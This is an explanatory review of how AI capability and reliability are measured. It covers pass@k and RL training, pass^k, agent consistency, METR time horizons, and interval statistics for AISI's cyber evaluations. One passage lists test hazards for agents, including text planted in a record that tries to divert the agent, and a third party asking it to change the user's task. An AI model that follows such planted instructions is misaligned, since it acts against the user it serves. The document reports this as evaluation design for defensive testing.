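On plain pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model scored clearly higher at every *k* on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. The 2025 result is better evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The models differed little on two easier sets of mathematics problems, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to Minerva's many physics problems and free-form answers, since the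 training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

Their theory explains how rewarding only the final answer could improve reasoning. Suppose 10% of attempts use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, while unsound reasoning gives it 20% of the time. Overall, 27% of attempts give the right answer. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the average of its group, so sound attempts score higher on average and become more frequent. But in this example, two thirds of the right answers come from unsound reasoning, and the training rewards those too. In their training run, Wen and colleagues found that a substantial share of right answers still rested on flawed reasoning after the model was solving most of the easy training problems nearly every time.

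*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) gives a further reason for doubt. It cuts a model's written reasoning short to measure how much the answer depends on it, and tests whether a second model can tell from the reasoning which answer it supports. It concludes that rewarding answers alone doesn't ensure either property.

The CoT-Pass@K results are hard to reconcile with the manual checks by Yue and colleagues, because both require at least one right answer with sound reasoning. The two groups examined different models, and the manual checks covered only a handful of AIME problems. The automatic judge may also have made errors. It had to decide whether reasoning was complete as well as correct, and it may have marked down base models for skipping steps. The CoT-Pass@K results cover only one pair of models, so they show that sound reasoning can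 become more common after training, but not that it usually does.

### Counting only repeatable success

*Beyond Pass@k* deals with lucky answers by requiring a model to succeed more often. Its measure, Cover@τ (the Greek letter tau), is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. If $p_i$ is the success probability on problem $i$ and there are $N$ problems,

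$$\text{Cover@}\tau = \frac{\text{number of problems with } p_i \ge \tau}{N}$$

Model A solves every problem half the time, so its Cover@τ is 100% up to τ = 0.5 and zero above that. Model B always solves the same half of the problems, so its Cover@τ is 50% at every threshold above zero.

Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau \; d\tau$$

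All thresholds have equal weight at *k* = 1, but at *k* = 256 about 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%, so the score depends almost entirely on whether a model ever succeeds. In one set of probability problems from the study, the right answers had only 30 different values. The base model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts, but guessing at random among those 30 values would have solved about 97% of the problems within 100 attempts.

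The choice of threshold can change which training method looks best. In one experiment, researchers used several methods to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two kinds of algebra problem, then tested the trained models on integration problems. PPO is an older relative of GRPO, and KL-Cov is a method meant to preserve variety in the model's answers.

| Model | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
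| Before training | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% |
| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% |
| PPO | 57.9% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% |

GRPO ranks first if a model has to succeed in at least 20% of its attempts at a problem, but third if it has to succeed in at least 80%. On a harder group of tasks, the model met the lower threshold on 14.9% of problems before training and 22.7% after GRPO training. It met the higher threshold on 1.1% before and 12.0% after.

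These results show a large gain in dependable success. They don't refute the claim that the base model could already solve the problems occasionally, because Cover@τ at a high threshold excludes problems the model solves only occasionally. Any single threshold can also count a small gain and miss a large one. At τ = 0.2, a rise in success rate from 19% to 21% counts as a newly solved problem, while a rise from 0.1% to 19% doesn't. Like pass@k, Cover@τ checks only the answer, so a model that is dependably right for bad reasons gets full credit.

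### Longer training and outside help

Other researchers accept pass@k as the test but report that training can raise it at large *k*. The best-known example is *ProRL* (2025), which trained models for longer than usual. According to Wen and colleagues, it found new patterns of reasoning after training but also acknowledged a loss in coverage. *ProRL* attributed earlier negative results to training on a single subject and stopping before the model could explore. The run by Yue and colleagues fits the first part of that explanation, since it used only mathematics, but more training made its coverage worse.

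There is a simple reason why ordinary training has trouble with the hardest problems. GRPO gives each attempt $i$ in a group an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward (1 or 0), $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If all attempts fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight attempts per group, a problem with a success probability of 10% gives a mixture of successes and failures 57% of the time. At a success probability of 0.1%, this happens only 0.8% of the time.

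Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get round this. They first had the model attempt each training problem 256 times to find those it solved rarely or never. They then trained it on 20 to 43 solutions to such problems, written by a teacher model, and continued with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times for each of five models.

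Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models across two years of AIME problems and an easier set. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points on average, but results ranged from a loss of 18.2 points to a gain of 24.4. That range counts against the claim that this training never extends coverage.

The base models together left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, and the new method solved 226 of these. The base models could probably already solve some of them. A problem with a success probability of 0.2% would stay unsolved in 256 attempts about 60% of the time, so repeating the test on the base models would produce some new successes. The new method also failed on 38 problems that the base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved in total. Chance alone would produce about as many losses as gains, so most of the improvement is probably real.

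The source of the improvement is less clear. The teacher's solutions bring in outside knowledge, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model extends coverage, so the experiment can't show what reinforcement learning does by itself.

Some of the numbers also need checking. One model's pass@256 scores correspond to 53 unsolved problems, not the 86 reported. The starting scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B solved none of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems on the first attempt, but *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of about 20% on the same problems for the base version of that model. If the test conditions held the models back, part of the gain may come from adapting to those conditions.

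### A few decisive tokens

In a study published in October 2026, Zhang and colleagues examined what training changes within individual answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They also built a hybrid of the base and trained models. At each step, the hybrid compares the two models' most probable tokens. If these differ, it uses the trained model's token, and otherwise it samples from the base model. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the hybrid's tokens.

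| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The base and trained models tie at 256 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. But a hybrid, the base model with a few borrowed tokens, nearly matches the trained model on the first attempt and beats it at 256. That lead is statistically significant, although the hybrid's lead over the base model alone falls just short of significance. A similar pattern appeared with Qwen3-8B.

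Part of the gain from training came from the first word. The trained model almost always opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of that gain. The trained model also tended to write "Wait", but forcing the base model to write it at fixed points cut its score to 4.5%. The later tokens helped when the trained model selected them based on context, and most were ordinary words rather than signs of reflection.

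The study also tested sharpening directly by using power sampling to favour the base model's already probable answers. On a set of easier problems, this raised the base model's pass@1 from 71.1% to 73.5%, against 84.4% for the trained model. On AIME problems, it brought no consistent improvement. So "sharpening" is a misleading name if it suggests that training only makes the base model's likely choices more likely. Training changes which continuation the model is most likely to produce at certain points, although the base model could in principle have produced the same tokens.

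Zhang and colleagues show that a trained model can have learned something useful that isn't visible in its own coverage. They don't claim that training created solutions the base model could never write. They point out that a finite number of attempts can't reveal every solution a model could produce, and that their hybrid is a third system with its own probabilities.

### More frequent success or a new ability?

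Part of this dispute is factual. Researchers can test which problems a model solves before and after training, within a set number of attempts, and whether its reasoning is sound. So far, the results vary with the model, the problems and the training method. These studies used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

People who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether training added an ability, because they may define "ability" differently. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts before training and once in two afterwards. Yue and colleagues count a problem as within a model's potential scope if any sampled attempt solves it. The untrained model would probably meet that standard, since it has a 64% chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts. Cover@0.2 requires at least 20%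 of attempts to succeed, so by that measure the ability is new.

Harding and Sharadin's account of ability supports both sides. The untrained model doesn't succeed reliably, at least under these settings, but if a little further training makes it reliable, they would take that as indirect evidence that the ability was already there.

A user with a verifier could get the solution from either model, after a thousand attempts on average with the untrained model and two with the trained one. A user who can't check the answers gets nothing useful from the untrained model. The gap widens when a task contains several such problems in a row and nobody checks the intermediate results. With two problems, the chance of solving both is one in a million before training and one in four afterwards.

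*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training produces new abilities by improving small steps the base model can already do, which the model can then combine into solutions that were previously absent. For example, if a solution needs five steps and the model gets each right 20% of the time, it succeeds on average once in 3,125 attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, it succeeds 59% of the time. Training has only made each step succeed more often, but the model now usually produces a complete solution that 1,024 attempts would usually have missed before.

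So far, coverage has been a poor forecast of how well a model does on a single attempt after training. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 69.1% of the 821 competition problems at least once in 256 attempts. After training with one of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, it solved only 23.8% to 28.1% on a single attempt, depending on the algorithm. Coverage might still help forecast what training could achieve, because reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward.

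## How is reliability measured, and how far does it lag behind?

Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it suits work in which someone can discard the failures. A shop that lets an AI agent issue refunds can't do that, because each customer's request gets one attempt, and if the agent refunds the wrong amount, the harm is already done. The shop needs to know how likely the agent is to handle the same request correctly every time.

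### Success on every attempt

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring reliability in this kind of work with pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over a set of tasks. If attempts at a single task are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, pass^k is $p^k$. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt therefore has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

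The estimator mirrors the one for pass@k. If *c* out of *n* attempts at a task succeeded, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The numerator for pass^k counts selections of successes instead of failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, and an evaluator wants to estimate pass^4. Of the 210 ways to choose 4 attempts from 10, 70 contain only successes, so the estimate is 70/210, or 33%. Putting the observed rate of 0.8 into $p^k$ gives 41%. That shortcut is too high on average, because overestimating *p* raises $p^k$ by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. For pass@k, the shortcut is too low on average, so it makes an agent look more dependable and less versatile than it is.

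In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an online shop or an airline. It has a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing a database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the only correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. The conversation varies between attempts, but the request and the correct outcome stay the same.

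GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. A 61% chance of success on every task would have given a pass^8 of 2%, and always solving the same 61% of tasks would have given 61%. The real figure is between these, so GPT-4o handled some requests dependably and others only some of the time. The model is now old, but researchers still use the measure, for example in *CAST* (2026), a study of how to train agents that use tools.

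### Two years of agents

Agents have become much more accurate since then. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines whether they have also become more reliable by testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models date from early 2024 to 2026, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. They also attempted 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues left out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which left only small variations from the servers' arithmetic. Reasoning models don't let users set a temperature, so they ran at their providers'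 default settings.

Rabanser and colleagues took their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide it into four properties:

- **Consistency:** whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, each time it runs.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes with reworded instructions, failing tools and changes in data formats.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
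- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how much harm results.

Their overall score averages the first three. They report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Outcome consistency is the part of consistency closest to pass^k. Rabanser and colleagues calculate it by averaging $(2\hat p - 1)^2$ over all tasks, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded.

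With five attempts, a single task can contribute these scores:

| Successes out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

A model that fails every task on every attempt gets a perfect score. This is deliberate, since the measure is meant to show whether results repeat, whatever the accuracy. It separates the two imaginary models that both average 50%. Model B, which always solves the same half of the tasks, scores 1. Model A, which has an even chance on every task, would score 0 with unlimited attempts. (With five attempts it would score 0.2 on average, because five coin tosses can't split evenly and sometimes all land the same way.)

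Over two years of releases, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all models, including the newest. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Most models coped well with randomly injected tool failures, yet many did worse when the instructions were only reworded. The clearest progress was in calibration, the match between confidence and success rate.

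Part of the lag comes from how outcome consistency is defined. If a new model succeeds in 60% of attempts at a task its predecessor always failed, its accuracy and pass^k rise, but its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. Progress on tasks that models used to fail every time can therefore look like a loss of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and they suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Another possible reason is that small models fail the hard tasks every time, which counts as perfect consistency.

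The temperature settings may also have lowered newer models' reliability scores. Many older models ran at a temperature of zero, while the reasoning models sampled their tokens at random. Even so, the reasoning models were generally more reliable than comparable models without reasoning. The study is good evidence that agents' results still vary widely from run to run. It is weaker evidence about how the share of tasks that an agent completes every time has changed, because its overall score deliberately excludes accuracy.

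### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. A model that is always right is also consistent, and it can be certain of every answer without being overconfident.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but think it has little practical importance. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can still differ as models A and B do. If a model repeatedly fails on the same tasks, developers can study those failures and users can avoid giving it those tasks. Neither remedy works if the model fails on different tasks each time. High accuracy on a benchmark also doesn't show how well a model performs when the wording or the data format changes.

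The formula for outcome consistency shows how close to perfect a model has to be before the objection holds. If a model's average success rate is *a*, its outcome consistency is at least $(2a-1)^2$, and it equals that minimum when all tasks are equally hard. At an average of 60%, the score can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1, so accuracy barely limits consistency. The minimum rises to 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

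Recent models have come close to that range on some tests. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested agents on 618 tasks in a simulation of everyday apps for email, messages, shopping and payments. For the 13 models that made four attempts per task, it reports a floor, the share of tasks a model solved every time (pass^k with *k* = 4), and a ceiling, the share it solved at least once (pass@4).

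They ran each task in a clean version and in a version with up to four hazards:

- Someone other than the user asks the agent to change the task.
- Text planted in a record tries to divert the agent to another action.
- A message asks for something that requires an app the user's task doesn't involve.
- One of the agent's own actions returns an error that doesn't reveal whether the action took effect.

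A task might be to change the user's password for a payment app. In the version with hazards, a friend emails to suggest a different password, and the agent should ignore the suggestion.

The floors below follow from the models' pass@k scores, since the chance that four attempts all succeed is

$$\text{floor} = 4\,\text{pass@}1 - 6\,\text{pass@}2 + 4\,\text{pass@}3 - \text{pass@}4$$

| Model and version of the tasks | Floor | Average success rate | Ceiling |
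|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, clean | about 87% | 92.5% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with hazards | about 17% | 29.5% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, clean | about 86% | 92.4% | 96.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, with hazards | about 31% | 45.8% | 61.2% |

Of the clean tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at least once in four attempts, it solved about nine in ten on all four. If it had had a 92.5% chance on every task, it would have solved only 73% of the tasks on all four attempts, so its failures were concentrated in a small group of tasks. A weaker model in the same test, Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, solved 65% of the tasks at least once but only about 8% on all four attempts. On these tasks, the results support the objection, since the models that solved nearly all of them also did so reliably.

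The hazards made both models much less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 38% of the tasks in its ceiling every time, and Claude Opus 5 solved half of those in its own. The two had looked almost equally reliable on the clean tasks, so high reliability there didn't predict which model would be more reliable with the hazards.

Lia and Dipta count a fall in the ceiling as a loss of capability, and a widening gap between floor and ceiling as a loss of reliability. By this standard, all 13 models lost more capability than reliability. But four attempts are few for distinguishing the two. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task would fail all four attempts 41% of the time, and the task would then count as beyond its capability.

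The width of the gap can also mislead. The hazards narrowed it for Qwen3.5 122B-A10B from 57 points to 31, but only because its floor, the share of tasks it solved on every attempt, was already near zero and had little room to fall.

### The same question in other words

Real users don't repeat a request word for word. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions about facts and mathematics. A language model wrote the rewordings, and the researchers discarded any that were too similar to the original or failed either of two automatic checks that the meaning was the same. They used deterministic decoding so that differences between answers would come from the wording, not random sampling.

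They then counted how many questions each model answered correctly under every wording, and how many under at least one. These figures resemble pass^k and pass@k, except that the wording changes between attempts. The table shows some results for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

| Model | Original wording | Every wording | At least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
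| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 40.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 65.2% | 44.1% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 81.8% | 69.8% | 87.6% |

GPT-4.1's score of 76.3% overstates how many of the questions it could answer reliably. Of the questions it answered correctly, it got nearly a quarter wrong, or declined to answer them, under at least one other wording. Reasoning narrowed the gap for Qwen3-32B from 31 points to 18, although the two results cover somewhat different questions.

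The average score hid most of this. GPT-4.1 averaged 73.7% over all wordings, less than 3 points below its score on the original questions, because rewording made some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and the changes largely cancelled out. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to wording by dividing a model's average accuracy on reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals. This measure can miss such instability, so wording may affect their agents more than they report.

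Faghih and colleagues treat success under at least one wording as a sign of knowledge that the model doesn't always retrieve. But as with pass@k, each rewording is another chance to be right by luck. Adding rewordings can only raise the share of questions answered correctly under at least one wording and lower the share answered correctly under all of them, so the gap depends partly on how many rewordings the researchers used. Some rewordings may also have changed the meaning. Human annotators who checked about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed with the automatic checks in 92% to 98% of cases. If 2% of rewordings were faulty and each question had five, about one question in ten would have at least one faulty rewording. A stricter check by several models left the conclusions unchanged. The study included no models from 2026, so it can't show how far newer ones have closed the gap.

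### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. The tasks are mostly in software and research engineering, and METR measures each one's length by recording how long skilled people take to do it. It then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it reaches 80%. A one-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people an hour, however long the model takes.

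The two horizons can be far apart. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. (METR has since revised its tasks, and newer models have longer horizons.)

The gap is wide because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. METR's curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

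where *t* is the length of the task, $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon and *β* determines how steep the curve is. The odds of success are one to one at the 50% horizon and four to one at the 80% horizon, so the 50% horizon is $4^{1/\beta}$ times as long. For Claude Opus 4.5 it is 10.7 times as long, which gives a *β* of about 0.58. With a curve this shallow, doubling the length of a task reduces the odds of success by only a third. Halving the length improves the odds just as slowly, so the task has to be much shorter before the model succeeds four times out of five.

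A time horizon is also an average over tasks. At its 50% horizon, a model may have an even chance of solving each task, like model A, or may always solve the same half of the tasks, like model B. The 80% horizon shows how much shorter tasks must be for the model to average 80% success, but not whether it would solve the same tasks again.

### A constant risk of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the fall in success rates. Perhaps an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. This is the compounding of errors again, with minutes in place of steps. If the risk per minute, or hazard rate, is *r*, the chance of getting through a task of length *t* is

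$$S(t) = e^{-rt}$$

An agent then has a half-life, as a radioactive substance does. Setting $S(t)$ to 0.5 and to 0.8 gives the two horizons:

$$h_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{r}, \qquad h_{80} = \frac{\ln 1.25}{r}$$

The hazard rate cancels when one is divided by the other:

$$\frac{h_{80}}{h_{50}} = \frac{\ln 1.25}{\ln 2} \approx 0.32$$

So the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon for every agent. For Claude Opus 4.5, this predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 minutes that METR found.

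In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used a more general curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the risk of failure can rise or fall during a task:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here *λ* sets the time scale, and *k* (unrelated to the number of attempts) determines how the risk changes. The risk is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Ord was persuaded because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model, and usually around 0.6. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. For the people in METR's data, *k* was about 0.37.

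With this curve, the ratio between the horizons becomes $0.32^{1/k}$. The table applies it to Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 289 minutes.

| Assumption | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk (*k* = 1) | 3.1 | 93 minutes |
| Typical AI agent (*k* = 0.6) | 6.6 | 44 minutes |
| Human (*k* = 0.37) | 21 | 14 minutes |
| METR's result | 10.7 | 27 minutes |

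METR's result lies between the typical agent's pattern and the human one. Ord had therefore expected Hamilton's estimate of *k* for Claude Opus 4.5 to be closer to the human value, and was puzzled that it was similar to the estimates for other agents. He suspects noise, because there is little data on any single model.

If two workers have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower *k* succeeds more often on very long tasks and less often on very short ones. The human figure therefore doesn't mean that people are generally less reliable than agents.

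A falling hazard rate also doesn't have to mean that an agent becomes steadier as it works. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and a mixture of constant risks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon over the whole mixture is about 3 hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes. The ratio is 4.5 instead of 3.1, although the risk never changes within a task. Most of the early failures come from the hard tasks, so the survivors are increasingly the easy ones. (The slow rise of coverage under repeated sampling has a similar cause.)

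### The 50% bar

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, objects that a 50% success rate is too low a bar. Few employers would say someone could do a job if they failed at it half the time, and a reader who hears that a model can do five-hour tasks may easily assume it succeeds more often than that.

Ord reports that METR concentrates on the 50% horizon because it is easier to estimate reliably. A success rate near 50% gives the evaluator plenty of successes and failures to fit a curve to. At 99%, there would be one failure in a hundred attempts, and a few faulty tasks could change the result completely. If correct work were marked wrong on 2% of a test's tasks, even a perfect model could not score 99%. Researchers found errors in far more than 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks.

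The low 50% threshold matters less for measuring how fast models improve. In Hamilton's analysis, *k* barely changed from older models to newer ones, and nearly all the progress came from *λ*, which stretches the whole curve. If this continues, horizons at all success rates will grow in proportion, so when the 50% horizon doubles, the 80% horizon will double too.

An 80% horizon that is 10.7 times shorter than the 50% horizon is 3.4 doublings behind. If horizons double every six months, that lag is about 20 months, and by then a model should succeed 80% of the time on tasks where today's model succeeds 50% of the time.

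Marcus's objection still holds for deciding which tasks to hand over, and using an 80% horizon only partly addresses it. Ord thinks much useful work needs a success rate of 99%. On a Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6, the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of five hours could do tasks of only about 15 seconds with 99% success. But METR's curve fits the existing data slightly better, and in Ord's comparison it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. The data aren't enough to tell which curve is right, because the two differ most for very short and very long tasks.

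## How many attempts justify saying that a model can or cannot?

Evaluators often have only a few attempts from which to judge whether a model can do a long task, because each attempt uses a lot of computing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had this problem with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. One of AISI's tests is a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

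AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published that month, reported that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, so the success rate had apparently doubled in a month.

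### Three successes in ten

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of exactly $s$ successes in $n$ attempts is

$$P(s) = \binom{n}{s} p^s (1-p)^{n-s}$$

Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a wide range of success probabilities. A model gets exactly three successes 20% of the time if its success probability $p$ is 20%, 27% of the time if $p$ is 30%, and 12% of the time if $p$ is 50%.

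A 95% confidence interval gives that range. The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, finds the values of $p$ at which the observed count becomes implausible. If $p$ were 6.7%, the chance of three or more successes would be only 2.5%, and if $p$ were 65.2%, the chance of three or fewer would be 2.5%. The interval for the April result is therefore about 7% to 65%, and the same calculation for the May result gives 26% to 88%. The 95% means that if evaluators used this method on many tests, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true value.

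Many evaluators use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. The table compares this formula with the exact method and with a Bayesian interval that treats all values of $p$ as equally likely before the test.

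| Successes in ten | Normal formula | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 31% | 0.2% to 28% |
| 1 | −9% to 29% | 0.3% to 45% | 2% to 41% |
| 3 | 2% to 58% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 61% |
| 6 | 30% to 90% | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% |

If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, the normal formula gives an interval that includes negative probabilities. If all ten attempts fail, the interval shrinks to the single point zero, which would mean that ten failures prove the model can never succeed. Even with 100 data points, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues. They recommend the Bayesian interval or a similar one by Wilson, because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary.

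One success proves that $p$ isn't zero, provided the grader was right. It proves little more, since after one success in ten attempts the exact interval still reaches down to 0.3%. The April result therefore showed that Claude Mythos Preview could complete this attack at least sometimes, but not how often.

### Did the newer version improve?

The two exact intervals overlap from 26% to 65%, so both versions could have the same success probability. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if they did. In that case, all 167,960 ways of distributing the 9 successes among the 20 attempts would be equally likely. The older version gets three or fewer successes in 31,060 of them (18.5%), and six or more in the same number. The probability of a gap of three or more successes in either direction (the p-value) is therefore 0.37, far above the usual threshold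 of 0.05.

This doesn't show that the versions were equally good, because such a small test would usually miss even a large improvement. If the true success probabilities were 30% and 60%, ten attempts with each version would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 12% of the time. AISI would have needed between 40 and 50 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that comes to at least 8 billion tokens.

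A Bayesian calculation instead gives the probability that the newer version is better. If all success probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the two counts put it at about 90%. The newer version is therefore probably better, although the counts alone don't establish it.

Other results also suggest that the newer version is more capable. It completed AISI's second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while the older one had never completed it, and AISI describes the newer version's cyber results as stronger overall. Equal counts also call for caution, because two models with the same count could still have very different true success probabilities. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the older version of Claude Mythos Preview.

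Partial results contain more information than a count of complete successes. The older version got through 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model in that test, Claude Opus 4.6, got through 16. But ten attempts at 32 steps aren't 320 independent trials, because an attempt that gets stuck at step 10 also misses all the later steps.

### When every attempt fails

An evaluator who has seen only failures can't prove that $p$ is zero but can calculate how large it could plausibly be. The chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

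$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which leaves

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failures in a row | Rule of three | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.30% |

(The exact bound for ten failures is 26% here and 31% in the earlier table because the earlier intervals leave 2.5% on each side, while this bound puts the whole 5% on one side.)

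A report of failure is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. In April, AISI wrote that Claude Mythos Preview could not complete the second simulated attack, but didn't say how many times the model had tried. A model with a 30% chance of success would fail five attempts in a row 17% of the time and ten in a row only 3% of the time.

The same equation shows how many attempts an evaluator needs to find a rare success. For a 95% chance of at least one success, $n$ must be at least $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$. That means 5 attempts if the model succeeds half the time, 29 if it succeeds one time in ten, and 299 if it succeeds one time in a hundred.

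With the Bayesian method, an evaluator can also estimate the chance that the next attempt will succeed. If all values of $p$ were equally likely at the start, that chance is $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ failures, or about 8% after ten. The estimate never reaches zero, partly because this starting assumption gives no special weight to the possibility that the task is impossible. An evaluator with good reason to think the task impossible would estimate a lower chance.

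The same formulas apply to a model that has never failed. After 100 successes in a row, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, argue that evaluators should go further and estimate the chance of getting through a given number of future tasks without a failure, as engineers do for other software. With the simple starting assumption used above, the chance that the next $m$ attempts all succeed after $n$ successes is

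$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 100 flawless attempts, the chance that the next 100 will also be flawless is only 101/201, or about 50%.

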